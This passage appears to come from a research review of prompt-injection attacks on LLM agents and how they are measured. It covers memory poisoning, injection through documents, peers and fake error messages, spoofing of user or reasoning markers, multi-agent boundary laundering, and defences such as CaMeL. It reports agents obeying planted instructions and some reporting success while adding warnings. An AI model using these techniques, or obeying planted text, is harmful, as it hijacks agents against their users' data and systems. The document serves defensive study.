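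An attack can last partly because the agent adds poisoned records to its memory. When it obeys a planted instruction, it saves a record of doing so, and a later search may return that record as an example to follow. With the rewritten text, 63% of A-MEM's poisoned search results included records the agent had saved this way.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from all four AgentDojo suites, then repeated the runs with about 50 earlier conversations already in memory. The table gives each rate with an initially empty memory, followed by the rate with the conversations:

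| Memory system | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed when retrieved | ASR over later tasks | Runs with any later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 11.8% → 12.3% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 20.8% → 29.0% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 25.7% → 0% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 16.9% → 13.3% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
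| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 11.3% → 12.0% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell for every system. For A-MEM and Memora, the whole drop came from the injected text being retrieved less often; when the model did read it, it followed the instructions about as often as before. Letta changed most, going from the highest ASR to zero. It keeps a block of core memory that the agent sees in every session, and Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affect what enters that block. If so, Letta's result depends on whether the attack arrives early, and a new user's agent would be at greater risk than a long-time user's.

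These rates are much lower than MINJA's 76.8%, but most of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. Dong and colleagues tested only queries about the victim, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including travel bookings after an attack aimed at bank transfers. In the mixed runs that began with an empty memory, the ASR for tasks in the targeted suite was between 11% and 38%. Counting by run also raises the figures. With Memora and a full memory, the attack succeeded in 5.3% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of runs.

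The model and the memory system also have to be tested together, because which model looks safer can depend on the memory system. Yang and colleagues tried the rewritten texts on GPT-5.4-mini in runs that stayed within one suite. Its ASR over later tasks was 0.3% with Graphiti and 49% with Memora, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were 9% and 30%. None of the four models in the study was its developer's strongest, so the results are weak evidence of how often a leading model would obey a poisoned memory.

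The earlier conversations were also general, such as requests for documentary recommendations, and had little to do with the tasks that followed. Sunil and colleagues' result suggests that legitimate records weaken a planted entry's effect much more when they are on the same subject. An agent that had already made dozens of legitimate payments might therefore resist a planted payment instruction better than these figures suggest, but Yang and colleagues did not test this case.

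## Experiments that send one instruction by different routes

The attack success rates for emails, documents and memories were measured with different texts, goals and models, so comparing them can't show whether an agent trusts one source more than another. Testing this requires sending the same instruction to the same agent by several routes. In the best-known such experiment, Lupinacci and colleagues gave 18 models a harmful command from a user, from a retrieved document and from another agent. Every model obeyed the other agent at least once, including three that had never obeyed the document. The researchers concluded that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their tables support this conclusion rather weakly.

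### Three applications and a harmful program

Lupinacci and colleagues built three small applications and ran them on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. In each application, an agent could run commands on a computer, and the attacker wanted it to install a harmful program. Once running, the program contacted the attacker's machine, so the researchers could detect a success without relying on a judge.

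In the direct test, the user's message contained only the attack. In the retrieval test, an honest user asked a question, and the agent fetched a document in which the researchers had hidden the attack as tiny white text. They put the whole attack in one passage alongside harmless content to make the search more likely to return it. In the peer test, one agent read the same kind of poisoned document and could call a second agent, which had access to the terminal.

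The researchers combined two wordings with three versions of the command to make six attack texts, and ran each text up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable to a route if any attempt succeeded. By this rule, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) were vulnerable to commands from the user, 15 (83.3%) to commands in the document and all 18 to commands from the peer agent. Llama 4 resisted both the user and the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document. The claim that models obey a peer when they refuse other sources is based on these three models.

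A July 2025 version of the paper tested 17 models and reported much lower rates. Direct attacks succeeded against 7 models (41.2%), retrieval attacks against 9 (52.9%) and attacks through a peer against 14 (82.4%), though the text and tables disagree on some rates. Direct attacks had the lowest success rate in that version but a higher rate than retrieval attacks in the later one. Two models in the July version obeyed the document but resisted the peer, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking in which models always trust peers most. If one successful attack is enough to count a model as vulnerable, extra attack texts and runs can raise the number of vulnerable models but not lower it, so the two versions' rates are comparable only if each model faced the same number of attempts.

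### Counting attack texts instead of models

The current version's appendix gives the outcome for every combination of model and attack text, 108 for each route. Counting those combinations produces lower rates and a smaller gap between routes:

| Route | Models with any success | All combinations | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94%) | 80 of 108 (74%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 47 of 54 (87%) |
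| Document | 15 of 18 (83%) | 63 of 108 (58%) | 27 of 54 (50%) | 36 of 54 (67%) |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) | 49 of 54 (91%) | 39 of 54 (72%) |

Counting a model as vulnerable to a route if it obeys any of the six texts hides large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet both get the worst possible score, three vulnerabilities out of three, but GPT-4o-mini obeyed all six texts by every route, while Claude 4 Sonnet obeyed one from the user, one from the document and four from the peer. Of the 15 models that count as vulnerable to the document, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Devstral each obeyed only one text. If an entry in the appendix records a success in any of up to three runs, the success rates for single attempts are lower still.

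The difference between 74% for the user and 81% for the peer could easily be due to chance. Of the 18 models, six obeyed more texts from the peer than from the user, five obeyed fewer, and seven obeyed the same number. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 account for the whole gap, and these four may really be more likely to obey a peer than a user. Among the other 14, the user's attacks succeeded slightly more often than the peer's.

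The ranking also depends on the wording. With the first wording, the peer route was far more successful than the user's message, and with the second it was less successful. This is odd if the second agent sees only the command, as in the peer attack that Lupinacci and colleagues show in their appendix, because the wording should then make no difference to it. The likely explanation is that some of the failures happened earlier, when the first agent read the poisoned document and didn't pass the command on. The peer route needs two agents to comply:

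P(success) = P(first agent passes on the command) × P(second agent runs it)

The 81% combines both steps, so it understates how often the second agent obeyed a command that reached it. The tables don't show by how much.

Lupinacci and colleagues also report that every compromised model still gave the user a correct answer, in both the retrieval and the peer test. But their appendix shows wrong answers in 5 of the 63 successful retrieval attacks and 8 of the 88 successful peer attacks. In those cases, an attentive user would have had some chance of noticing a problem.

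### What changed along with the sender

The three tests would show that trust in peers causes the difference only if they were alike in everything except the sender. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that they were, because the agents had the same internal structure in all three applications. That rules out differences in the agents' design, but the agents did not all receive the same text.

In the direct test, the agent received the command with one of two persuasive wordings. One used odd spelling and urged the agent to act at once, and the other told it to disregard what it knew and made running the command a condition for answering. In the peer test, the second agent received the bare command. Lupinacci and colleagues take this to suggest that agents need little persuasion when the command comes from a peer. But the persuasive wording may have made the models suspicious in the direct test.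 Nobody tested the bare command from a user, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the sender from the effect of the wording.

The appendix gives good evidence that wording matters this much. The model identified the user's message as malicious in 27 of 54 combinations with the first wording and in 6 with the second, although the sender and the three commands were the same. Claude 4 Opus refused all three commands in the first wording and obeyed two of them in the second. A model that refuses a user's oddly spelled demand might well run the same command if the user simply typed it.

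Five models identified a message as malicious but ran the command anyway. This happened in 11 combinations, all with the first wording.

The agents' standing instructions also differed. The agent in the direct test was told that user requests could contain commands. The second agent in the peer test was told that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations, which almost tells it that their requests are authorised. Both sets of instructions asked for secure behaviour, but neither explicitly prohibited dangerous commands. An agent that runs a peer's command may therefore be following its developer's instructions rather than trusting its peer.

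A further test with restricted tools supports the same conclusion. Lupinacci and colleagues took three of the models and replaced the terminal with a tool that only checks whether a network address responds. All three still ran the harmful program when the user or the document attached the command to an address. None did when the instruction came through a peer, because the second agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. This made the peer route the safest of the three. When the researchers switched to a file-search program that can also start other programs, all three models obeyed the peer again.

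Lupinacci and colleagues explain these results by saying that models treat access to a tool as permission to use it. This seems to explain their data better than special trust in peer agents does, because it also covers the 17 models that obeyed the user. It also suggests giving agents narrower tools, a practical remedy that doesn't depend on who sends the command.

### The same text in 36 places

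Guo and colleagues avoided the problem with wording by planting the same text in different places. Their coding, workplace and AgentDojo-based office tasks, described earlier, offer 36 places for the text, such as a documentation file, a calendar entry, a restaurant review or a Slack message. They used 24 attacker goals. Scripts check whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal, and the success rates again count only runs in which the agent read the planted text.

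On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 obeyed text in the documentation (a README or a to-do file) 2.6 times as often as the same text in a code or data file. For comparison, the researchers also placed the text at the end of the user's own message and in the description of a tool. The table separates the two goals that GPT-5.4 pursued most often when it met them in files:

| Location of the text | List all files | Add insecure database code | Average of five other goals |
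|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 3% |
| To-do file | 61% | 59% | 1% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 2% |

The advantage of documentation comes almost entirely from those two goals. For the other five, which include copying and deleting a sensitive system file, documentation did no better than code and data files. GPT-5.4 seems to follow instructions in a README when they are ones a README might plausibly contain, so it is too broad to say that agents trust documentation.

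The first two rows bear on the missing control in the peer experiment. When the same text was in the user's message, GPT-5.4 usually obeyed it, even for most of the more harmful goals. GPT-5.4 wasn't among the 18 models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested, but the result makes it plausible that a bare command from a user would often have succeeded in their experiment too. *ASPI* (2026), a study of agents that stop to ask the user a question, also found high success rates, often above 80%, when the attack arrived through the user's channel. Letting the agent ask for clarification didn't reduce them.

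In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, by contrast, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones, but the route wasn't the only difference. Participants wrote different texts for each route, and direct attackers had to ask openly for something the agent wasn't supposed to do.

Models differ in which sources of planted instructions they follow. On the office tasks, GPT-4o obeyed text on web pages and in reviews about 60% of the time and text in emails about 28% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to text in shared documents and calendar entries. On the coding tasks, like GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5-mini followed instructions in documentation more often than instructions in code. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the two documentation files in under 5% of runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. It usually obeyed the documentation when it read it, but an attack planted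 there would mostly fail because the agent rarely opened the files.

Guo and colleagues checked several other explanations for the effect of location, including reading order, since an agent may obey whatever it reads last. They ran one workplace task with four locations in all 24 orders, for 1,440 runs. The success rate ranged from 3.5% to 6.8% across positions in the order, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the differences between locations were also small, from 1.4% for Jira to 6.9% for Slack, so the test is better evidence against an effect of order than for an effect of location. The result for order also fits Rashidi's experiment, in which placing the text later mainly reduced delivery.

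The position of the injected text within a document mattered for some agents. GPT-4o obeyed text at the end of a document 51.2% of the time and text at the start 39.5% of the time. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4's rates were nearly the same, at 13.0% for the end and 12.6% for the start. Attacks were also less successful on longer tasks. GPT-5.4's average attack success rate on coding tasks fell from 23.8% when the user asked for one thing to 10.7% when the user asked for four or five.

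### Separating the place from the text

An attacker can choose both what to write and where to put it, and Guo and colleagues estimated how much each choice is worth. They attacked GPT-4o on the office tasks, starting with a standard template in a random location. They then moved the template to the location that had worked best in training, and finally replaced it with text from a model they had trained to write injections:

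| Test cases | Template, random place | Template, best place | Trained text, best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacker's goals | 25.6% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| New user tasks | 38.8% | 77.1% | 81.8% |

When the attacker's goals were familiar and only the user's tasks were new, moving the template nearly doubled its success rate, and improving its text added little. With new goals, the text mattered more. The test sets had only 30 and 24 cases, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

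Choosing a good location doesn't take much skill. On the office tasks, simply ranking locations by past success gave the attacker a 53% success rate on the first try, compared with 42% when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to pick a location for each case. A benchmark designer who relies on intuition or a model to decide where to plant the text may therefore underestimate the risk.

Better text made the difference against GPT-5.4. The trained attacker succeeded in a third of cases, while standard templates in the same places always failed. The successful text that the paper prints worked by imitating the user. It opens with a marker that mimics the start of a user's turn, then repeats the user's own task with the harmful step added in front.

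GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of the injections that failed against it and openly rejected only 0.7%, whereas GPT-5.4 openly rejected about a third.

### Text that looks like the user or the model itself

Ye and colleagues tested how much an injected command's success depends on looking like a user message. They planted the same command in a web page with many wrappers around it. Some wrappers imitated the markers that various models use for a user's turn, some imitated those for a tool's output, and others were arbitrary text. The agent always received the page as a tool result, so the command's source never changed. An attack succeeded if the agent sent a file of secrets to an outside address.

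The researchers also used the classifier described earlier to measure how strongly the model's internal activations represented the text as the user's. This measure predicted success even among wrappers that declared the same role. A wrapper that labels text as the user's therefore works partly because of how the model represents that text, and two wrappers with the same label can have different success rates.

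Attackers can sometimes do better by imitating the model's own reasoning than by imitating the user. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) compared malicious requests written in each style. When the attacker enclosed the imitated reasoning in the markers that normally surround reasoning, it succeeded against the open model MiniMax-M2.5 in 42% of runs for one harmful goal and 50% for another. Without the markers, the rates were 8% and 10%. The user-style version failed in every condition, and the agent usually warned about it.

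The wording changed along with the apparent source, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the source. The results still fit the role-confusion explanation, and they show how much a result can depend on how the attack is disguised. A researcher who had tried only the user-style text would have reported that MiniMax-M2.5 resisted the attack completely.

### Changing the role while keeping the words

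Two sources in a model's input usually differ simultaneously in their position, the role the software gives them (system, user or tool) and any label that names them. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these separately. In their tests, two or more sources contain incompatible but harmless instructions, such as to use different styles for naming a data field, and a program checks which one the model followed. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models.

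Position had a large effect on which instruction the models followed. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. Moving an instruction from the user's message into a document also changes what comes before and after it, and that alone can change which instruction a model follows.

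Giving an instruction an official role, such as system or user, protected it much less than the role's purpose suggests. Developers put their rules in the system message, which is supposed to outrank everything else. Laddha and colleagues sent the same policy in the real system message and as labelled text in a user message. For choices about which tool to call or where to write a file, every model they tested followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Some models also favoured the user only modestly over a tool result. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B chose the user's line over the tool's in 53% of cases, and Qwen3.5-27B in 76%.

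The researchers' keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies to conflicts between two sources mentioned the conflict or hedged. The study tested only harmless requests and open models. Models may respond quite differently to malicious requests, and the leading closed models may follow roles more reliably. The study also didn't include a peer agent as a source.

### Changing the name on the message

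Other experiments leave the message where it is and change who it claims to come from. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) did this with messages that asked an agent to depart from the task its user had set. Across 16 models, agents acted on the request at similar rates whoever the named sender was. These are the results for some recent models, among the runs in which the agent read the message:

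| Model | Acted on the message | Finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.7% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.9% | 31.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.2% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.4% | 65.0% |

These rates are far higher than the 0% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the AgentDojo tasks of Guo and colleagues. The messages are probably harder to recognise as attacks because they read like ordinary requests from people involved in the task, whereas the AgentDojo note follows a familiar pattern of attack. The system prompt also told the agents to act on their own and never ask for confirmation, which ruled out the obvious way to resolve a conflict. They could still have stopped and explained the problem, but they did so in fewer than 6% of runs for every model in the study's breakdown. Acting on a colleague's request is a less serious failure than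 installing a harmful program, so the figures shouldn't be read as rates of hijacking.

A sender's name might matter more if it implies rank. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent asked another to answer unsafe questions, and the experimenters gave the asker either higher or lower status. The other agent complied more often when the asker had higher status. The agents had no tools to misuse, and a language model judged the answers, with moderate agreement from human checkers. Still, the result suggests that whether one agent obeys another depends partly on their relative status.

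Brand names can have a similar effect. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examined how a sub-agent's displayed identity influences the orchestrator that receives its answer. The orchestrator acted on a risky answer in 72.0% of cases on average, even when a sub-agent contradicted it. Hiding the identities was the most consistent defence. Verifying them backfired because it made the label on the risky answer more credible. The orchestrator apparently took confirmation of who sent the answer as evidence that the answer was sound.

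Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, comes closest to testing the claim about trust in peers. One agent sends another the same harmful request with different text around it. The receiving agent gets no label, a weak label or a strong one stating that messages from other agents are untrusted. In half of the labelled cases, the attacker also adds a header that makes the message appear to come from the local user. Han counts anything short of an outright refusal as a breach, even if another safeguard then stops the harmful action.

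With an honest header, the strong label lowered the breach rate by 56 to 61 percentage points compared with no label, and the weak label lowered it by a quarter to a half as much. So a written warning can remove much of whatever trust the models give other agents by default. In the peer test of Lupinacci and colleagues, the standing instructions did nearly the opposite, telling the second agent to expect operations from other agents. Their 100% result may therefore depend a good deal on that one sentence in the prompt.

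The forged header cut the strong label's advantage over the weak label, measured as an odds ratio, by a factor of about two (p = 0.022), although the strong label still helped overall. The size and even the direction of the effect varied with the agent software. Such a label is only text, and the model can't verify the header that contradicts it. Han didn't test cryptographic authentication, which would let the software reject a forged sender before the model read anything.

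The agent's memory had a larger effect than any label. Records of success on similar tasks made the agent more likely to comply with the harmful request, and records of failure made it less likely. When the memory contained both, the breach rate mostly returned to what it had been with no memory. These records weren't malicious, so two copies of an agent with the same model and the same warning about peers can respond differently to the same message because of their past work.

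## Experiments on agents that delegate to other agents

Developers often split a large job among several agents, each with its own tools. This could protect the user, because the agent that reads strangers' emails need not be the one that can send money. It could also give attackers new ways to attack, because agents act on each other's messages. In Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment, all 18 models did so at least once. Several studies report that systems of agents are easy to hijack, but most of these studies never ran the same attack on a single agent, and the few that did got mixed results.

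### How an instruction changes hands

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator delegates to a database agent, which runs queries, and a notification agent, which sends emails and Slack messages. The user asks the system to summarize all job applicants' details in a Slack message to a colleague. The database contains an attacker's instruction to email the same details to an outside address.

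Each agent had a defence called CaMeL, which separates planning from reading. One model, the planner, sees only the request and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call. A second model handles whatever the tools return, for example by summarising it, but can't call the agent's tools. Text in a database record therefore can't add a step to the plan of the agent that fetched it. The attack worked anyway:

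1. The orchestrator's planner wrote a program to get the records from the database agent, summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent fetched the records, including the planted instruction. Its planner never saw them, so its plan did not change.
3. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary, which still contained the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The orchestrator's plan did not change either.
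4. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a second step, an email to the attacker's address.

This is boundary laundering. No agent let untrusted data alter its plan, but the third agent received that data as part of its instructions. Unlike the self-copying injections other researchers have studied, the planted text didn't need to tell any agent to copy it.

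Here the text reached a sub-agent from above. It can also travel upwards, when a sub-agent's report changes what the orchestrator does next.

### False error reports

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested attacks that pass upward from a subordinate agent to the orchestrator. The attacker tries to make the system run a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. The planted text imitates an error message stating that the system must run a file to read it. The agent that opened the file reports the error to the orchestrator, which treats the report as information about a task it assigned and asks the agent that runs code to deal with it.

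They used three open-source frameworks. AutoGen offered three ways of deciding which agent acts next, and Crew AI and MetaGPT one each, which makes five orchestrators. The four models all date from 2024, and only the two from OpenAI worked with Crew AI. With three versions of the error, two wordings of the user's request and ten runs of each combination, every pairing of model and orchestrator had 60 runs. The researchers altered the code-running agent so that it recorded an attempt to run the program, which avoided the need for a model as judge. The first four columns of figures give the attack success rate (ASR) when the user asked the system to open a malicious web page:

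| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary injection | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | not given | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

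The paper reports an average between 45% and 64% for each orchestrator, but its averages for AutoGen seem to come from another test, in which the malicious file was already on the user's computer. Averaging the rates in the table gives about 49% to 77%.

GPT-4o never ran the harmful program when a user asked for it directly, and refused outright 72% of the time, but the web page attack succeeded against it in 58% to 90% of runs. A model's refusals in a direct test therefore poorly predict what a system built on it will do. The Gemini results are weaker evidence for this, because those models never refused the direct request and carried it out in about 40% of runs.

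The comparison with ordinary injection is weaker evidence. Triedman and colleagues tested three injection templates from earlier studies, found that they almost never worked, and concluded that their own attack exploits something new in multi-agent systems. But their attack was also worded differently from the templates. A plausible error message might work better than the old templates even against a single agent that can both read files and run code, and they didn't test such an agent.

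Their logs are better evidence that dividing the work mattered. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote one itself, with a warning not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several others, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. A single agent would have had its own warning in its context when it decided what to do next. Triedman and colleagues don't report how many such runs there were, so it's unclear how much they contributed to the success rates.

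### AgentDojo with the tools divided up

For a larger test, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo. They kept its honest tasks and attacker's goals, divided the tools in each suite among two to four sub-agents, and added an orchestrator to delegate the work:

| Suite | Sub-agents (number of tools) |
|---|---|
| Office work | Email (9), calendar (7), files (8) |
| Banking | Transactions (7), files (1), account settings (3) |
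| Messaging | Slack (9), web pages (2) |
| Travel | Hotels (5), restaurants (9), car hire (7), flights with calendar and email (7) |

This division groups similar tools, so it doesn't separate reading from acting. Because the email agent both reads and sends mail, some attacks can succeed entirely within one sub-agent.

To check that dividing the tools hadn't made the honest tasks harder, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran them on both versions without attacks. They then ran all 949 attacks against each model on the new version, first with no added defence, then with CaMeL on each agent, and finally with a protocol of their own that also covers messages between agents:

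| Model | Honest tasks, one agent | Honest tasks, several agents | ASR, no defence | ASR, each agent protected | ASR, messages protected too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3% | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 22.7% | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

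The models completed about the same share of the honest tasks with one agent as with several. The paper reports an average rise of 0.7 percentage points with several agents, but its figures for the five models average 67.7% with one agent and 67.6% with several. The margin of error on each score is six to nine points, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. Flash Lite's low attack success rate is weak evidence of resistance, since it completed only about a quarter of the honest tasks.

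Peters-Gill and colleagues don't report attacks on a single agent, so the table has no column for them and can't show whether adding agents raised or lowered the ASR. The closest figure comes from Nasr and colleagues, who found that AgentDojo's standard note succeeded in 30% of 80 scenarios against a single agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. MultiAgentDojo appears to use the same note, and its rate for that model was 24.6%. With 80 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval around 30% runs from about 21% to 41%, so the two results are compatible with no difference. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, so delegation can't have done much harm there.

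### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues also give a general argument that securing each agent doesn't secure the whole system. The argument concerns control-flow integrity, which requires every tool call to follow a plan made in advance from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't add a new one. CaMeL gives a single agent this property.

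The argument covers systems in which agents form a tree and each agent calls those below it as if they were tools. It needs two assumptions:

- For every tool, some request leads the agent to call it and return the result.
- For any two tools, including sub-agents, some request leads the agent to call the first and then use its result in what it sends to the second.

Suppose an agent, A, has a tool that returns untrusted text. If A has a sub-agent, the second assumption means that some request will make A copy that text into the sub-agent's instructions. If A has no sub-agent, it must have a parent, and some request will make the parent fetch the text from A and then include it in a second instruction to A. In both cases, an agent plans from instructions that contain untrusted text, so the system lacks control-flow integrity even though each agent has it individually.

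The conclusion depends mainly on the second assumption, which is reasonable for ordinary systems, where agents send each other plain text. But the conclusion is only that some request makes an attack possible. Experiments have to measure how often users make such requests and how often the receiving model then obeys the planted text. On MultiAgentDojo, with CaMeL on each agent, the average attack success rate was 0.2%, or about nine successes in 4,745 attacks, and all of them involved boundary laundering. An attacker who knew about the defence could probably succeed more often than AgentDojo's old note did, since it wasn't written to exploit laundering.

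Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' own protocol, makes the second assumption false for instructions. Each message to a sub-agent contains an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a set of values that the sub-agent's planner can't read. In the job-applicant case, the notification agent's planner would know that it had to send some text to Julie but couldn't read the text. None of the 4,745 attacks succeeded, but only about nine had succeeded with CaMeL alone, so the design is a better reason to expect protection than this small difference. The design still has gaps, because the software that tracks where each value came from can miss some indirect dependencies.

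The tests also left out CaMeL's optional rules about where data may go. A rule against emailing private data to outsiders might have stopped the applicant leak, but only if the notification agent's software had a record that the summary was private. CaMeL on its own doesn't pass that record from one agent to the next, while multi-CaMeL does.

Protecting the individual agents causes most of the drop in task completion. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Agents with a fixed plan often fail when a task turns out partway through to need an extra step.

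### One agent with and without an orchestrator

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct comparisons. Its database agent can read a public table and, for privileged users, a private one that contains social security numbers. The attacker can write only to the public table. The attack can begin only when a privileged user asks a benign question that retrieves the planted text. The database agent must then fetch the private numbers and get the orchestrator to have a notification agent email them out. A run counts as a success only if the right data reaches the attacker's address.

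Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, only one of which used knowledge of the database's layout. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five benign questions and three database sizes, for 3,000 runs per model. They report the average number of runs per successful attack, so a higher number means a safer system. When attackers didn't know the layout, the average was 7 to 9 with GPT-4.1-mini, 14 to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 to 56 with GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini never leaked the data in those runs. Developers have since replaced all five models.

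For the comparison, the researchers removed the notification agent and changed the goal to copying the private data into the public table. They then tested the database agent alone and behind an orchestrator. The table gives runs per success for the small, medium and large databases:

| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12, 25, 42 | 8, 10, 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167, 250, 167 | 42, 46, 63 |
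| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23, 30, 39 | 24, 41, 62 |
| o4-mini | 250, 250, no success | 225, 500, 450 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no success | 78, 450, 500 |

The orchestrator made GPT-4.1 roughly three to five times as vulnerable and GPT-4.1-mini up to three times as vulnerable. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less vulnerable, and too few attacks on o4-mini succeeded to judge the effect. Naik and colleagues don't isolate the cause. One possible cause is that the orchestrator calls the database agent again after reading its report, which gives the planted text another chance to work.

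Adding agents did not consistently increase the risk. When the researchers added a report-writing agent and a calendar agent to the full system and repeated the same attacks, GPT-4.1-mini's results barely changed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacks succeeded less often, in one of every 33 to 46 runs instead of one of every 14 to 20.

Which model read the planted text mattered more. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the sub-agents, attacks succeeded once in every 6 to 16 runs. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the suspicious wording never reached Claude. With the roles reversed, attacks never succeeded in four of six conditions and succeeded at most once in 84 runs in the other two. A firm that puts its strongest model in charge of cheaper ones may therefore get less protection than it expects.

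Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated this attack five times with CaMeL on every agent, and the attack failed each time. Five failures alone are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 50%. The result is credible mainly because the attack needs the database agent to add a query to its plan, which CaMeL prevents.

### Studies with smaller samples or no attacker

Paul and Nandy tested 14 types of attack on their six-agent system, with 50 texts per type. The ASR was 43% for instructions in tool outputs, 31% for messages between agents, 28% for attacks on the orchestrator's coordination and 19% for direct attacks by the user. For each type they ran three models and reported only the highest rate. If all three had a true rate of 31%, chance alone would put the highest result five or six percentage points above that.

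The rate was lower for messages than for tool outputs, so the results don't support the idea that agents are especially obedient to each other, although the texts differed. The description of the message attacks also assumes that the attacker has already compromised one agent. If the tests started that way too, the 31% rate doesn't account for how hard it is to compromise that agent.

Paul and Nandy report that combining cryptographic signatures with a record of each message's origin cut the rate for messages to 2.8%. This is surprisingly low, since a signature only proves which agent sent a message, and a hijacked agent can still sign its messages. The record of origin may therefore account for most of the reduction. Paul and Nandy also report that all four of their defences together reduced the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, though their rates by category imply about 3.2%.

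In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) used the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents from different developers. The user was the attacker, and an agent running the small model Llama 3 8B passed requests to sub-agents that held a secret or read files. Each condition had five runs. Asking for a sensitive settings file worked in two runs, and it worked in all five when the attacker added a claim that the file was harmless. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six if the claim had no effect. A single request for the secret failed in all five runs. When the attacker could repeat the request up to 15 times, it worked in three of five runs, though the two figures count success differently.

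The same researchers ran a larger test of how a model chooses an agent to delegate to. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it does. For 106 flight bookings, the model chose between near-identical cards, and it picked the one with the more positive description about 98% of the time. An attacker who can list an agent might therefore attract work by describing it positively, without injecting anything.

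*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) also used five runs per condition in its multi-agent tests. Even without an attack, the robots completed the easiest task in only 40% of multi-agent runs, compared with 70% of single-agent runs, so the two systems' attack success rates are not directly comparable.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 1,488 conversations in which one agent holds sensitive information and another needs part of it for a legitimate task. They set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high, and counted how often it revealed more than the task required. This measures over-disclosure rather than injection. The rate rose from 5% at low trust to 41% at high trust with GPT, and from 5% to 71% with Llama 3 8B. Task success also rose with trust.

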